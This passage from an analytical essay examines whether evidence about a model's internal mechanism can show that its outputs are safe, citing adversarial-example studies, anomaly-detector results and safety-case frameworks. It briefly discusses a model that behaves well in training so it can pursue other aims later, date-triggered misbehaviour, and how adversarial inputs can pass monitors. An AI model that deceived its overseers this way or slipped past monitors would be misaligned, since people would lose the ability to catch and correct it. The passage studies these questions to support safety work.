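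These experiments match only the numbers that determine the decision. In the invertible network, the unused numbers must differ between any two different images with the same scores, so someone who examined the entire internal state could still tell the images apart. The experiments also set no limit on how much an image could change, so these are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The results count against a narrower inference, from "the part of the network that makes the decision is in a state we have tested" to "the decision is right".

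Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards scores that predict the label but does not require the network to use all the evidence for it. A second classifier, trained only on the numbers that the network did not use for classification, was more accurate than the network. They therefore changed the training to also make those numbers useless for predicting the label. On digits without the marker pixel, this reduced the invertible network's error rate from 57.1% to 34.7%, which is still high.

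### Certified answers that people reject

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for the same kind of failure within a perturbation limit. They altered MNIST digits so that people would see a different digit while the model's answer stayed the same. One method applied small rotations and shifts to training digits of other classes and started from the closest match. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and normal digits.

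With a max-norm limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically altered digits and 88% of the hand-edited ones. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at this limit. On 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with the people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with the people's labels 12% of the time.

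The proof behind the certificate correctly guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same within the perturbation limit. But the limit, which was meant to exclude changes that alter the right answer, allowed changes large enough to turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues show that no simple distance is likely to solve this problem. If a distance placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify everything correctly. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the original task.

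Training for robustness made this failure more common. At a limit of 0.3, an ordinary ResNet-18 agreed with people on 33% of the digits that people labelled differently after the change, while a network trained with PGD at that limit agreed on none. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the ordinary one.

This study held only the predicted class fixed, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues also fixed the scores or other internal values. It cites work that found the opposite effect inside robust networks, where it is hard to find two images from different classes with nearly the same internal representation. Robust training may therefore reduce failures in which internal values stay fixed while increasing those in which only the predicted class does. The measurements come from MNIST, the only image task for which networks could then withstand such large changes.

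### Inputs that nobody selected to make the model fail

A defender of the inference can drop the word "every" from premise 3. Most inputs do not come from an attacker, and a mechanism that has worked a million times will probably work the next time. Xu makes this argument to Filan for inputs from the same distribution as the tests. He adds that a monitor could flag any kind of processing that did not occur on a million trusted inputs and still raise few false alarms.

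His estimate is right if the monitor gives each input a single score for how unusual its processing is. A new input from the same source then has about a one in a million chance of being the most unusual of the million and one. But if processing can differ in a billion equally common and harmless ways, a million trusted inputs cover at most 0.1% of them, and the monitor would flag almost every new input. Xu hopes that models avoid this by reusing general methods.

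The statistical version is sound as long as the source of inputs stays the same. But then the million tests already put an upper limit on the likely failure rate, even if nobody knows anything about the mechanism. Knowing the mechanism would be most valuable when the source changes, because it might justify extending the test results to new kinds of input. That again requires premise 3 to hold, at least for most inputs. The 2025 studies that used language models' internal mechanisms to predict their answers to unfamiliar inputs support this for particular tasks, but it has to be established separately for each kind of mechanism and change of inputs.

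Inputs can also be selected for failure without an attacker. ARC illustrates this with the Fermat test, which composite Carmichael numbers pass as well as primes. There are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers below 10,000, so a number in that range that passes for every base is prime more than 99% of the time. But a search for multiples of 7, greater than 7, that pass will return only Carmichael numbers, such as 1,729, and the test will be wrong about every result. Similarly, an AI system that searches for actions with good predicted outcomes may find the rare cases where the prediction is misleading, because those cases score well.

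### Robust training as a reply

Another reply is that adversarial examples reveal a flaw in ordinary training, and that robust training removes the fragile features responsible. This is partly true, and certified networks show that robust training can produce guarantees. But these guarantees hold only up to the perturbation limit, and robust training may replace fragile features with ones that are too robust.

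In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, x₁ is 0.5 or −0.5, and the right answer depends only on its sign. Another value, x₂, is 1 or −1 and matches that sign barely more often than chance in the real world, say 50.5% of the time. But researchers often leave unusual cases out of their datasets, so the two might match 99% of the time in the data. A model that uses only x₂ is then about 99% accurate on that data, even when each coordinate changes by up to 0.99. Moving x₁ across zero takes a change of just over 0.5, which reverses the right answer but leaves the model's output the same.

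They suggest that MNIST has a similar feature, the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in that dataset but would be of little use for recognizing digits in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust models agree with people more often, but for large perturbation limits these models still did worse than the ordinary network. The defender therefore needs evidence that the remaining features are right for the task as well as hard to disturb.

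### Testing for the normal reason

ARC hopes that a monitor could tell when a good-looking output no longer has its normal reason, so that engineers would need premise 3 only for inputs the monitor does not flag. When it flags an input, engineers could take the system offline and retrain it on that input. ARC acknowledges that this may not be enough when even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic, or when people cannot judge the right behaviour on the flagged input.

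The reply works against failures that change the reason for an output, as when the model misbehaves from day 50. But an adversarial example that alters a predictive feature may pass the test, so the monitor would accept some of the exceptions that matter as normal.

The number of failures a monitor would catch depends on how a reason is defined and how good the instrument is. Johnston and colleagues report a best average AUROC of 0.852 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama in the more demanding case, where detectors learned only from trusted data. At 0.762, a detector shown one normal and one anomalous input ranks the normal one as more suspicious about a quarter of the time. The researchers conclude that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low but need to improve before anyone relies on them for high-stakes uses.

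### Ruling out failures and choosing tests

The best way to defend mechanism evidence is to give up the general inference and make specific claims. If a linear classifier gives zero weight to the left half of a picture, no change there can affect its answer, so no one needs to test such changes. Robustness certificates are another example. These conclusions follow from a complete calculation, not from the fact that the mechanism worked before.

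Incomplete knowledge of a mechanism can still help an engineer choose what to test. An engineer who notices that a classifier uses x₁ + 20x₂ knows to vary x₂, even though x₂ is always zero in the data. One who finds a date check can set the date to day 50 and check the output. Ordinary tests might never include either case.

The objections to premise 3 do not apply to this use of mechanism evidence, because it does not assume that M is safe on inputs nobody has examined. However, finding one dangerous check does not show that there are no others, and ruling out a failure requires knowing everything that could cause it.

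### When a changed mechanism is harmless

A change in mechanism also does not show that an output is unsafe. The claim that M is safe does not rule out other safe mechanisms. In the two-unit network, the distant input lies in a different linear region from the clean input, yet the network classifies both correctly.

ARC points out that a model may process an ordinary input in an unusual way, or an outlier in the normal way. Xu and Filan discuss a model that has only seen dates before 2024. A monitor that flags any change in a constant would treat the start of 2024 as an anomaly.

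The Alice and Bob experiment measured one form of this problem. The faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer. On those questions, a standard detector on Mistral separated the two groups about as well (AUROC 0.828) as on questions where the rule gave a wrong answer (0.790). The detector picked up a difference in processing, as intended, but many of the answers it marked as suspicious would have been correct.

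False alarms can outnumber real ones even with a good detector. Suppose one input in 10,000 leads to a failure, and a detector flags 90% of failures and 5% of harmless inputs. On average, it will flag about 500 harmless inputs and 0.9 failures in every 10,000 inputs. Only about one alarm in 560 is real, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but weak evidence of danger by itself.

### From image classifiers to language models

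The logical point also applies to language models, since a fixed model uses the same weights for its right and wrong answers. The measurements from image networks are harder to apply to language models because they depend on tiny changes to pixels, which have no direct equivalent in text. They also depend partly on linear regions, which models with smooth units or attention do not strictly have.

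The experiments by Johnston and colleagues, and the earlier arithmetic test by Keenan and colleagues, show that researchers can sometimes detect a change in a language model's processing. But the researchers had trained these models to have two ways of answering. The results do not show whether a small change to a prompt can make an unchanged mechanism give a wrong answer, or how often this happens. Prompts that get around a model's safeguards do not answer these questions either, because their success alone does not reveal which mechanism produced the response.

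Johnston and colleagues also found that detection was generally worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models they studied, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Mechanism evidence in safety cases

Developers can include mechanistic evidence in a safety case to inform a decision about a model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The practice comes from industries whose machines are well understood. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that traditional safety cases assume stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack. It lists seven kinds of evidence, including mechanistic evidence, test results, formal methods, expert judgement and data from use.

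*Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) gives mechanism evidence a larger role. It argues that interpretability can help make models safe in ways other methods cannot, because it can identify the components that cause an output. It proposes treating interpretability as a design principle instead of a check after training, but acknowledges unsolved problems such as units that respond to several unrelated things. Identifying causes helps with premise 2 but does not establish premise 3, because the same component can cause both right and wrong answers.

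*Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives a reason to want such evidence: a model may behave well in training to pursue other aims later, and behavioural tests are not a reliable defence against this. But the survey says it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with such failures either. It lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks, and warns that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

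The format of a safety case can help expose that weakness. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that each claim must rest on evidence or on smaller claims, and that the case should deal with "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. Its case concerns a different technique, in which AI systems debate each other, and it concludes that the argument is not strong with current methods. In a case based on mechanism evidence, an adversarial example would be a defeater for premise 3. Developers could answer it with a certificate for a stated set of inputs or with tests aimed at the suspected weakness, but not by repeating that the mechanism is familiar.

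Safety cases always contain simplifications, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers show each one is "true enough" for the decision at hand. "The same mechanism handles this input" is one such simplification. It might be true enough for deciding which tests to run first, but not for justifying the release of a system whose rare failures could kill people. The decision-maker must also record what they do not understand and whether it matters. For evidence about a mechanism, that record would include the parts of the network the explanation leaves out and the kinds of input on which nobody has checked it.
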